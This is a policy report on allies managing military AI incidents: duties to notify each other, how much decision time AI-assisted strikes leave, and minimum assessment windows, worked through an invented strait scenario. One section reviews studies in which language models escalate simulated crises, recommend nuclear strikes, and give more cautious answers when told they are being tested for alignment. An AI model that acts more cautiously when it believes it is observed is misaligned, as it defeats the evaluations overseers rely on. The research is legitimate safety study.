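Shugart cites scenario exercises suggesting that such measures may fail in a full crisis, but he gives no details of them, so they are weak evidence. But the incentive he describes is plausible. In a crisis, governments might want to use uncrewed craft provocatively, because they can lose a drone without losing lives and so show resolve without going to war. The MQ-9 collision did not lead to war, and it might have been much harder to contain if an American crew had died.

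Governments may honour a duty to notify for longer than they honour limits on behaviour, because notifying is easier under pressure. A state that does not want war still benefits from telling the other side that a strike was a mistake. It benefits less if the admission would expose a weakness or humiliate its leaders. Even in peacetime, India took two days to acknowledge that it had accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022.

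### When an incident is serious enough to report

Outside the military, regulators are trying to define which AI incidents require an urgent report. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) reviews the existing rules and sets out eight criteria to apply in sequence. They include whether AI was a cause, whether the incident falls within the scope of the rules, and whether it is on a short list of incidents that need immediate action. That list covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and loss of control by the developer. The remaining criteria concern links to earlier incidents, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible harm in other countries, and near misses.

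Each incident is placed in one of three categories. "Escalate" calls for international coordination, "alert" for sharing information or offering support, and "discard" for no international response. Apart from the cases on the immediate list, an incident normally qualifies as "escalate" only if it reaches level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale and spreads across borders.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases, including a cyber-espionage campaign, a flood of sexualised deepfakes and an exposed database. Five cases escalated, two produced alerts and three were discarded. One of the discarded cases involved the Lavender and Gospel systems, which the Israeli military reportedly used to identify targets. Because the framework follows the exemptions in existing law, it screened out this case before anyone assessed the harm. The researchers do not themselves propose excluding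 military systems.

Allies could not simply remove the exemption and use the rest of the framework. The first criterion is whether AI caused the incident, which nobody would know after the sinking in the strait. The framework allows for degrees of confidence, but it still excluded an alleged poison plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed. Existing numerical thresholds would not suit allies either. California's law on advanced AI models, for instance, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The deaths of the eleven sailors in the strait would fall far below that threshold, even though they might start a war.

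Other features would transfer well. The framework groups incidents with a common cause, so several minor misfires by the same type of boat could together require a report. It also includes near misses and leaves out intent, which officials can rarely determine in the first hours. Its designers observe that AI developers usually have the best view of a developing problem and the least incentive to report it. Ally A would be in the same position, and a duty to notify would matter most when A would prefer not to report an incident.

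### Prospects for binding rules

Governments are unlikely to create a binding notification rule for autonomous weapons soon. At a February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of non-binding principles, and the United States and China were not among them. UN talks in Geneva that November ended with a pledge to create rules on autonomous weapons, but the pledge left open whether those rules would be binding.

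The Geneva process could still help by giving governments common terms. But it mainly deals with which weapons states may use and how much control people must keep over them, so a resulting treaty might contain nothing about whom to contact after an accident.

Less formal measures have better prospects. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control because countries are still working out their own policies, and point to confidence-building measures as another tool. States sometimes give notice without any agreement. China has refused to sign a launch notification agreement with the United States, but it warned Washington before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific in 2024. Allies need less persuasion than rivals to share such information, and they could adopt a common form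 for urgent notices without waiting for the talks in Geneva.

### What a notice between allies would contain

The elements below are this report's synthesis of these agreements and failures, and no existing text contains them all. The right-hand column shows what Ally A might have sent at half past three, when it knew very little about why its boat had fired.

| Element | Ally A's first notice |
|---|---|
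| What happened, where and when | A patrol vessel sank in the strait shortly after 3 a.m., with an unknown number of casualties |
| Whose weapon may be involved | One of Ally A's armed uncrewed boats |
| Whether the danger continues | The other boats are still at sea, and A has ordered them to hold fire but has not confirmed that all have received the order |
| Whether a person approved the attack | Not yet known |
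| What the sender does not know | Why the boat fired, and whether data from another ally's radar contributed |
| What the sender plans to do next | No further action except self-defence before the next update |
| What evidence it is preserving | The boat's records and the network's radar data |
| Who will answer questions, and when the next update is due | A named duty officer, with an update at 4:30 a.m. |

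The duty to notify would begin when an autonomous or uncrewed system may have caused death or serious damage, hit friendly forces or prompted a threat of retaliation. A loss of control that endangers another state should also trigger it, even if nobody has been harmed yet. "Immediately" would need an outer limit, perhaps one hour from when any headquarters learns of the event, so that Ally A could not wait for its ministers to agree on an explanation.

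The notice should go to the other allies' military operations centres and governments at the same time. Each centre would confirm that it had warned its own forces nearby, the step that failed in Russia in 1995. A notice should not count as an admission of legal responsibility, or lawyers would delay it.

If the hour passed without a notice, Allies B and C could assume that the boats were still dangerous, move their ships away and call a meeting without proving a threat. They should not treat the silence as proof of guilt, since A's communications might have failed along with its boats. Ally A would also want to send the coastal state some of the same facts, above all the order to hold fire. It should tell B and C first, because the coastal state may act on that assurance while B's and C's ships are still within range.

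## Decision time: what AI-assisted strikes leave for consultation

An urgent notice helps Allies B and C only if they still have time to influence what Ally A does next. Military AI could take that time away, because it can find targets and match weapons to them much faster than officers can. American forces used such AI on a large scale against Iran in 2026. Several European allies heard of that war late, but mainly because Washington had not told them rather than because of AI's speed.

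### When consultation fits

Consultation fits if allies can finish it before someone has to choose a response:

*n* + *a* + *c* ≤ *D*

Here *n* is the time to notify the allies, *a* the time to assess what happened, *c* the time to confer, and *D* the decision time. Adding *n*, *a* and *c* gives the slowest case, because ministers can start conferring while analysts are still assessing the evidence.

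Decision time depends in turn on three other intervals:

*D* = *W* − *d* − *p*

*W* is the time between the event and the last moment a response would still be useful, *d* is the delay before the government learns of the event, and *p* is the time it takes to prepare and carry out a response. If a missile launcher will drive away in an hour, the news takes five minutes to arrive, and an aircraft needs 30 minutes to get there, leaders have 25 minutes to decide.

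In the strait, the coastal state announced at 4 a.m. that it would attack at dawn. Suppose dawn is at 6 a.m. and Ally A is considering bombing the shore battery before it can fire. The allies need 90 minutes: 10 to notify one another, 35 to assess the evidence and 45 to confer. These figures are invented to illustrate how AI can leave either more or less time for consultation.

| Situation | Minutes until the battery fires | Minutes to prepare and carry out the raid | Decision time | Do 90 minutes of consultation fit? |
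|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | 120 | 40 | 80 | No |
| Ally A plans the raid with AI | 120 | 20 | 100 | Yes |
| The coastal state also uses AI and can fire at 5:15 | 75 | 20 | 55 | No |

With AI, Ally A can prepare the raid faster and so order it later, which gives its allies more time to consult. The coastal state's AI takes that extra time away. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), autonomous systems could speed up a war so much that a country afraid of losing quickly would escalate, but they could also help countries buy time.

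Allies get the extra time only if A is willing to wait. If A attacks as soon as its plan is ready, A's choice prevents the consultation that its software made possible.

### Which steps AI shortens

AI most clearly saves time in finding a target and choosing a weapon. Erik Lin-Greenberg's 2020 article *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* describes an American exercise in which a space sensor detected a simulated enemy ship but could not identify it. The network automatically called in a reconnaissance system for a closer look. AI then picked the best weapon available, and a nearby destroyer received the targeting data. The process was much shorter than it would have been without AI, though the article gives no times.

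Warnings also travel faster. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) traces how news of a missile launch over the Korean Peninsula would pass through sensors, automated processing and command networks before reaching a person. Each layer speeds up the warning but gives an attacker another place to interfere. Allies may therefore receive a warning sooner but need longer to verify it.

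AI could lengthen the assessment in other ways. Lin-Greenberg warned that an adversary could fake a video of one ally's leader criticising the alliance or threatening something rash, and that the other allies would lose time working out what that leader really intended. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) think American intelligence agencies will probably each use their own AI systems, so a president may receive conflicting assessments in a crisis. Three allied governments, each with its own system, could easily have the same problem.

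AI does little to shorten the remaining steps. Someone still has to wake a minister, and an ambassador may need instructions from home before agreeing to anything. Maven, the American military's main AI system for planning strikes, can summarise intelligence reports and draft possible courses of action, so a minister might get a usable briefing sooner. But a shortage of briefings probably wasn't why NATO was still discussing its response eleven days after missiles fell in Poland in November 2026.

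Allies have lost decision time before. Until 1978, analysts thought the Soviet Union and its allies would need 30 days to prepare an attack on Western Europe, which gave NATO's leaders a week to decide how to respond. Lin-Greenberg writes that as Soviet-bloc forces improved, the warning time fell to 14 days and the time for deliberation fell to four days. In response, NATO gave its senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures, streamlined its communications and practised alerts more often.

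That precedent is mildly reassuring. Warning time fell by 16 days but deliberation by only three, so most of the lost time came from other preparations. Four days is also plenty of time for a meeting, and the same remedies would do much less for allies who had only four minutes.

### The pace of the strikes on Iran

The software company Palantir built the Maven Smart System for the American military. It is an AI decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, picks out possible targets and helps staff plan strikes on them.

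CENTCOM counted 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the war and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity (2026). Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that after three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day.

At first, the public knew about Maven's part in this mainly from unnamed sources. In March, OODA Loop carried a press report in which three people familiar with the system said it was helping to find targets and rank them by priority. Maven was being used with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Al-Monitor noted that the Pentagon and Palantir would not comment, and assumed that Maven had played a central role.

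The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, confirmed in May that American forces had used Maven in strikes throughout the campaign. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports that classified use of the system rose by 89 percent from one month to the next. At one point, users went through about 20 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) a day. These figures show that staff relied heavily on the system, but they do not measure how much faster anyone made a decision, and the Pentagon declined to give examples.

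A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. A staff that works on 2,000 targets at once and spends two days on each also finishes 1,000 a day. Planners probably prepared much of the first day's list before the war began. Vision of Humanity describes a system designed to cut targeting decisions from days to seconds. That may be accurate for some decisions, but nobody has published how long the Iranian targets took.

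No allied government could have discussed 300 targets a day one by one, but it could still discuss which kinds of target were acceptable, and those talks do not have to keep pace with the bombing. According to *The E3 and the EU in response to the attack on Iran* (Maślanka, 2026), on 1 March, the second day of the war, Britain, France and Germany jointly reserved the right to act against Iranian missile and drone launch sites in coordination with the United States. They agreed within about a day, by which time American forces had hit more than 1,000 targets.

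### The school in Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Breaking Defense reports at least 175 deaths. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that about 120 children were killed.

Explanations for the strike differ. Breaking Defense cites reports that out-of-date intelligence led to it, and Al-Monitor cites media reports that the building had once been used as a military complex. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials also blamed ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir responded that there was no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what part, if any,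 Claude had played in this one. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. An old record may have listed the building as military, the software may have passed the record on, and an officer may have approved the strike without checking. Outsiders cannot tell how much each step mattered until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

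Urgency is a poor explanation in any case, because a school does not move and analysts could have checked recent images of it weeks earlier. The length of the target list may have mattered more, because reviewers had to divide their attention among all the targets. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. A large military can manage that if it starts early enough. An ally with its own images might also have spotted the school, but only if American planners had shown that ally the list before a surprise attack.

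### The argument from speed

Many writers on military AI fear that it will leave no time for deliberation. In a recent example from Watson's *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, an AI system detects unusual fleet movements near a disputed strait. Other software moves missile defences into position and draws up options for a strike. Within minutes, political leaders receive a briefing with recommended responses, while it is still unclear who is doing what. If they believe that waiting could be fatal, restraint may seem irrational.

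Applied to allies, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI shortens the time between detecting a target and striking it.
2. Allies consult one another during that time.
3. Therefore, AI leaves them less time to consult, and eventually none.

There is good evidence that AI shortens the time from detection to strike, though nobody has published reliable figures from the Iran war. Whether allies would consult during that time depends on the attack. A government that plans a strike for weeks can consult its allies long before anyone detects the final target, but a government under fire cannot.

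The argument also assumes that governments would consult if they had the time. Two recent attacks give reason to doubt this.

### Notice of the attack on Iran

The United States had been negotiating with Iran over its nuclear programme before the attack on 28 February 2026, so the attack was not a reaction to something that had happened minutes earlier. European governments immediately called for the talks to resume.

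President Emmanuel Macron said that France had been "neither informed nor involved", according to Maślanka. AP's *World leaders react cautiously to US and Israeli strikes on Iran* (2026) quotes France's junior defence minister as saying that France knew something would happen but not when. Both statements can be true if French officials had inferred that something was coming without being notified.

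Germany's government said it received notice of the attack only on Saturday morning. AP did not report who told Berlin or whether the bombing had already begun, and said it was unclear whether allies had advance warning. Britain probably knew more, since Prime Minister Keir Starmer had refused to let American forces use British bases for the attack.

A message on the morning of an attack is notification at best. Washington had at least several days to ask Paris and Berlin for their views. It may have had a sound military reason not to, because a leak could have let Iranian commanders hide their launchers or fire first. It may also have expected objections. Starmer told Parliament on 2 March that he considered the attacks illegal. Both reasons would have applied equally if American officers had picked every target without AI.

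### Notice of the strike on Doha

On 9 September 2025, Israel fired missiles at a meeting of Hamas leaders in Doha, Qatar. The strike killed five members of Hamas and a Qatari security officer, but none of the group's top leaders. Qatar is a close American partner and hosts the largest American base in the region, so the United States had an interest in hearing about the plan.

Axios' *Israel's attack in Qatar infuriated Trump advisers, officials say* (2025) gives the American account. Axios' *Scoop*, published the following week, gives a conflicting account from Israeli officials.

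| Question | American officials | Israeli officials |
|---|---|---|
| How did Washington find out? | The US military saw Israeli jets heading for the Gulf and asked for an explanation | Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu telephoned President Trump at about 8 a.m. Washington time |
| Where were the missiles by then? | In the air by the time Israel explained | Not yet fired |
| Could Trump have stopped the strike? | No | Yes, if he had objected |

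The first reports of explosions came at 8:51 a.m., so the Israeli version puts the call about 50 minutes earlier.

Neither account is neutral, since the White House had reason to distance itself from an attack on a partner and Israeli officials had reason to share the blame. Netanyahu's office publicly endorsed the White House version after the Israeli account appeared, but an Israeli official had already told Axios that Israel had decided to go along with the American denials. The American statements also conflict with one another. Trump's press secretary said the US military had informed Trump, who immediately sent his envoy, Steve Witkoff, to warn Qatar. Trump later said he had learned of the attack when the public did.

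Even if the call took place, it may not have been consultation, because the Israeli officials did not explain whether Netanyahu asked for Trump's view or just told him what was about to happen. Fifty minutes, less the missiles' flight time, was enough for Trump to object but hardly enough for him to hear from his advisers and speak to Qatar first. On the American account, there was no decision time. Just Security's *Israel's Strike on Doha* calls the message a "technical notification" and reports that it contained no details of the location. Qatari officials said the American warning reached them as the missiles struck.

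Israel had much longer. Netanyahu's top adviser, Ron Dermer, met Witkoff and Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner in Miami the day before the attack. According to a source with direct knowledge, Dermer already knew about the plan and did not mention it. Israel could have consulted Washington at that meeting, but the American officials were waiting for Hamas to answer a peace proposal and would probably have objected.

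Just Security points out that governments often give notice of a strike to show resolve while lowering the risk of a wider war. Iran did so in June 2025, when it warned Washington before attacking the American base at Al-Udeid in Qatar. American defences intercepted the missiles. Iran's warning was more useful to the United States than the one it received from a partner three months later.

In the Doha attack, as in the attack on Iran, the attacker had time to consult and chose secrecy, so slower targeting software would not have given Washington or Paris earlier notice. Faster targeting could still make such secrecy easier, because shorter preparation gives allies fewer signs to notice.

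### When someone is already shooting

The argument from speed is much stronger when forces are responding to an attack. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide, too little time to consult London. Lin-Greenberg makes the same point about missiles fired at Europe, noting that NATO considered giving lower-level commanders authority to intercept them because political leaders would have no time to confer.

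Allies lose little in such cases, though, because even before AI nobody expected commanders to hold a meeting before intercepting a missile.

Consultation is difficult when a response has to be fast and would escalate the conflict. Suppose a mobile launcher on the coast fires at Ally B's frigate and will drive away in ten minutes. Without AI, the allies would probably not find it in time, so they would have no strike to discuss. With AI, Ally A can locate the launcher in two minutes and hit it in another four. That leaves four minutes to decide whether to extend the fighting to the coastal state's territory, which is too little time to consult.

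Even so, AI has created a new opportunity to escalate, with no time for the allies to discuss it, rather than taking away a discussion they used to have. Ally A could let the launcher go and raise the question of future attacks with B and C, but its commander would have to explain that choice to the frigate's crew if the launcher fired again.

Erskine and Miller distinguish AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war from automated self-defence, in which a machine's response could start one. They cite a scenario by Deeks in which autonomous underwater vehicles accidentally start a war, partly because a vehicle cannot recognise a warning shot. In that case no government would have decided to go to war, so a government's last real chance to consult its allies would have been before it deployed the vehicles. Erskine and Miller call the prospect of AI shaping decisions to go to war speculative,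 although they expect it to happen soon.

### What wargames add

Real crises offer few examples of allies trying to consult while autonomous weapons are in action, so researchers have used games. The best known is a 2020 game from RAND, an American research organisation. Its lead author, Yuna Wong, describes the set-up in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the game, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every country had autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether conflicts would escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions at that speed.

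Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation has published an account of each move in the game. Japan and the United States held a naval exercise near disputed islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was sunk. China also shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.

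Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that." China launched missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The foundation's account points at least as much to misunderstanding. The American players could not work out what the lone destroyer was for, and China may have thought it safe to attack uncrewed craft. Japan and the United States took the most important step, sinking the submarine, deliberately, after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable. The account describes no moment when they wanted to confer but ran out of time.

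The game also suggests a drawback to keeping people in charge. Japan and the United States left most decisions to humans, which made their own moves less escalatory but allowed China to set the pace. But this was one game with one group of players, and its designers had to imagine the technology. RAND called the study exploratory and asked for more games.

Researchers have since run several games, though they mostly address other questions. *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that CSIS ran as a randomised trial in 2023, in which human decision-making remained central even when players had AI. A game by CNAS and Stanford University's Hoover Institution placed large uncrewed fleets in a South China Sea crisis, with the United States supporting the Philippines. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the players backed Shugart's idea of adopting rules for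 uncrewed craft without waiting for China. That finding offers little evidence of how Washington and Manila would confer.

A Hoover game in autumn 2025 dealt with the problem more directly. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), by a journalist who took part, describes a crisis over Taiwan in which an AI-enabled defensive system causes events to get out of control. These events were part of the game's script, so they show what worried the designers but are not evidence that such a system would behave that way.

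A more direct test would give several allied teams the same incident and deadline, provide only some with AI-assisted targeting, and measure how long each team took to notify, assess and confer. It should also include a planned attack with no deadline, to see whether teams with hours to spare told their allies at all.

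## Minimum assessment windows

The attacks on Iran and Doha showed that governments may choose not to consult their friends even when they have time. A minimum assessment window is a period in which allies check evidence and hold off any escalatory response. It addresses only the hours after an incident that nobody can yet explain. Existing consultation clauses don't require such a wait, so allies would have to write its terms from scratch.

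### The terms of a window

The assessment window could start when Ally A learns of the sinking, or when Allies B and C confirm that they have received A's notice. Starting at confirmation encourages A to notify its allies quickly, because every minute of silence postpones when A may strike back. If the window started when A learned of the sinking, A could stay silent for an hour and then tell its allies that most of the window had gone. Any ally should be able to start the window, since B's radar might show the sinking before A reports it. An ally that does not answer within ten minutes should count as having confirmed, or it could delay everyone else.

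While the window is open, no ally may carry out an escalatory response to the incident. The rule has to bind every ally, because B might want to hit the shore battery that threatens its frigate even if A does not. Allies may still carry out interception, rescue and surveillance, and move ships out of range.

The allies also have duties during the window, which make it more than a delay. Ally A hands over the boat's records, specialists from all three countries examine them, and ministers then confer.

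Only a head of government, or a minister acting for one, should be able to shorten the assessment window, and only because waiting would expose people to a further attack. That government would have to tell its allies why before it acted. Otherwise the window ends at a fixed time, whether or not the allies agree. If it stayed open until they agreed, one ally could block another's plan by prolonging the discussion, and consultation would in effect require consent.

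Unlike a ceasefire, a window binds only the allies, so the coastal state does not have to accept it or even know about it. It delays retaliation without ruling it out, so A may bomb the battery once the time has run out, even if B and C object. A window is also much longer than a pause before a single shot, which gives one operator a moment to look at a screen.

### Precautions during the wait

Ships and aircraft will keep moving during an assessment window, and sensible precautions can make a crisis worse. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to interpret a warning. A deployment that keeps options open may look to the other side like preparation for an attack. RSIS suggests asking whether a response is visible and reversible, whether it creates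 commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows later choices.

Those questions help to sort what Ally A might do in the strait.

| Action by Ally A | Visible to the coastal state? | Reversible? | During the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a raid on the battery | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Moving ships out of range | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Sending bombers towards the coast | Yes | Yes, until they release their weapons | Only if A shortens the window, and after telling B and C |
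| Publicly accusing the patrol vessel of attacking first | Yes | Hardly | Held back until the allies have seen the evidence |
| Bombing the battery | Yes | No | Forbidden |

The accusation is on the list because it would commit A to an explanation that its own records might contradict an hour later.

### Five seconds, and half an hour

Two published proposals would also make armed forces wait, one for much less time and the other only in a nuclear war.

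Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that the US Congress require a human decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous system makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the requirement for a mission but would have to notify Congress. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* explains that the rule would exempt systems that stop projectiles already in flight, such as Trophy, which protects vehicles from anti-tank missiles and has to react in milliseconds.

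The five-second figure rests mainly on research about drivers. People taking back control of an automated car needed about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of their surroundings, and they gained little after about seven. For an upper limit, ARI cites research in which position data about ten seconds late made it harder to identify friendly forces. This is weaker support, because working from old data is different from having longer to think.

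ARI says that the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds before the British Tornado was hit in 2003. The RAF inquiry put the time at about a minute. If the inquiry is right, a five-second rule would have changed nothing, and ARI does not claim that the rule would have saved the aircraft. The second Patriot accident, on 2 April, is more instructive because it shows that a pause protects nobody if a step that crews think of as preparation can start the attack. After the Tornado's loss, the US Army kept its launchers on standby so that firing would take a deliberate human step. An officer then ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically.

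Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Prove It Before You Use It* that the United States should stop relying on the option to launch its nuclear missiles while an enemy's are still in the air. That option allows about 30 minutes from warning to launch. The launch sequence takes at least five, leaving at most 25 to detect the attack, assess it, reach the president and decide. They propose instead a delayed launch order, an idea they credit to the retired admiral James Winnefeld. The president could cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the forces would still carry it out if the president died or lost contact with them.

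Neither proposal sets aside time for allies to confer. Five seconds is barely enough for one operator, though it might have prevented the sinking in the strait because a person would have had to approve the shot. The nuclear delay could last half an hour or more, but it is meant to let the president compare sensor readings or wait for the first impact. A president could telephone London or Tokyo in that time, but would be expecting warheads to land. The cancellable order would still be useful to allies with one important change.

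### The patrol vessel, minute by minute

The times below are invented. They are based on the same assumptions as before, that Ally A sends its first notice at 3:30 a.m. and that the coastal state will fire at dawn, 6 a.m.

| Step | Minutes | Finished at |
|---|---|---|
| B and C confirm A's notice, and the window opens | 10 | 3:40 |
| A transfers the boat's records and B its radar data | 20 | 4:00 |
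| Specialists assess the evidence | 35 | 4:35 |
| Ministers confer by telephone, and the window closes | 45 | 5:20 |

If a raid on the battery takes 40 minutes to prepare and carry out, A must order it by 5:20 for the bombs to fall by 6 a.m., when the missiles are due to launch. If AI planning cuts the raid to 20 minutes, A can deliberate until 5:40. A has this time because it notified its allies early. Had it waited until 4 a.m. to tell them, the assessment window would have closed at 5:50, and even the faster raid would have arrived ten minutes after the launch time.

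There is not enough time for the 45-minute window if the coastal state can fire at 5:15, because A would have to order the faster raid by 4:55, 20 minutes into the ministers' call. A could shorten the window, citing the expected launch time, or move the ships out of range and keep the full 45 minutes. Moving the ships seems better if they can get clear in time, since nobody yet knows whether the patrol vessel did anything wrong.

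Suppose the coastal state fires two missiles at B's frigate at 4:45. If the window covered interception, the captain would have to wait 35 minutes to shoot at missiles that will arrive in one or two minutes. No navy would accept such a rule. With interception exempt, the captain can fire at once and the ministers can keep talking.

The missiles do strengthen the case for hitting the battery, which may fire again. Ally A could shorten the window, but its raid still needs 20 minutes. A cancellable order would help, because A could order the raid at 4:45 a.m. and keep the power to recall it until 5 a.m., giving B and C 15 minutes to object. But the coastal state might see the aircraft coming and fire everything it had left.

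If jamming cuts A off from its allies at 4:10, the window should keep running, because pausing it would let the coastal state prevent any response by jamming. A should try other channels and still wait until 5:20 unless it has grounds to shorten the window.

Ally A's aircraft that are already on their way should turn back unless they receive confirmation. This is the opposite of the rule in the nuclear plan, where an order has to stay in force after contact is lost because the attack may have killed the person who could repeat it. Ally A's government will still be there to order a raid the next day.

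### Whether people use extra time well

An assessment window is worth the delay only if people use it to catch mistakes. Most of the experimental evidence concerns decisions made in seconds, so it applies more directly to ARI's proposal than to a call between ministers.

The largest test, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries ten or seven seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then saw a recommendation, which they were told came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it 23 percent of the time.

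The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most, so a little knowledge apparently makes people too trusting. The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of time, because the harder rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft people could see.

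In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. The gap may not be due to military training, since the cadets took the test three years after the public did and are students rather than commanders.

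Because the rate of rejected advice is high, people could use the extra time in an assessment window to reject a correct reading. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in AI-assisted pathology, tested time pressure more directly. Under a time limit, people relied more heavily on the AI, and their performance fell by more than the time limit alone would explain, but they did not follow wrong advice more often. More time should therefore reduce the damage from bad advice, even if it doesn't stop people from accepting it. Allies could guard against this by having each country's specialists write down a judgement before they see the software's conclusion.

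### Language models in simulated crises

Staff with an extra hour may spend some of it asking a language model for options, and researchers have repeatedly seen such models escalate. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, which are now badly out of date. In each run, one model played all eight countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. All five models escalated at the start.

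Simple instructions can reduce the problem. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran a version of that game with Mistral-7B, which they expected to be hard to restrain. Its average escalation score fell by 57 percent when they told it to write out de-escalation strategies before acting, and by 48 percent when they lowered its temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. They ran each version only ten times, and the model was small even for 2025.

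In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2 escalated simulated nuclear crises much further in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played 21 games against one another, and no model ever made a concession. On a scale where 1,000 means all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

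This result is a problem for assessment windows, which also have a known end. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) found something similar in 320 short games played by GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. War broke out in 65 percent of ordinary games and in every game where the models knew in advance which round would be the last. Letting the models exchange messages lowered the rate of war to 42.5 percent.

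The end of a window is a much weaker deadline than these. In Payne's games, a side that was behind when time ran out had lost, and in Chupilkin's, nothing came after the last round. When the allies' window closes at 5:20, A may act but does not have to, and it will be dealing with the coastal state for years. Still, staff who consult a model would be wise not to describe 5:20 to it as the last chance to strike.

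More reasoning does not always make a model less likely to launch a strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models in a game where one side could destroy a defenceless opponent. In a scenario it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs. The rate rose to 93 percent when Touchent instructed it to write all its analysis in English, but was 37 percent when the instruction specified Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

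A single answer from an AI model is also unreliable. CSIS and Scale AI put 151 nuclear-policy scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and collected about 380,000 answers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers about escalation. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. Three allies who each asked once could easily bring three different recommendations to the ministers' call, even if they used the same software.

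A scenario's wording also affects how models act in disputes between allies. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a game about sovereignty over Greenland. They escalated in 10.7 percent of cases at first and in 28.6 percent when the scenario emphasised coercion.

Newer models may also be willing to start a war, and tests may understate how willing they are. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war. The average was 20.7 out of 100, but it fell to 7.3 when one added sentence told the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. If a ministry tells a model that it is being tested before a crisis, it may see more cautious advice than its staff will get during one.

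### Objections to waiting

An enemy that knows about the window could fire from a mobile launcher and use the next 100 minutes to hide it. This would make retaliation less effective, though only slightly when the target is a fixed battery or an airfield. An enemy could also make a series of small attacks, each meant to restart the window, so a new attack should never restart it and should be grounds for shortening it. Falcone and colleagues respond to the larger fear that delay invites attack by arguing that an attacker gains little from confusing its victim if it still expects retaliation later.

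ARI concedes that its proposed five-second pause would put American forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia fields weapons that fire at machine speed. That disadvantage matters in a firefight, where seconds decide who survives, but it has little bearing on whether to bomb another country's coast an hour after an incident.

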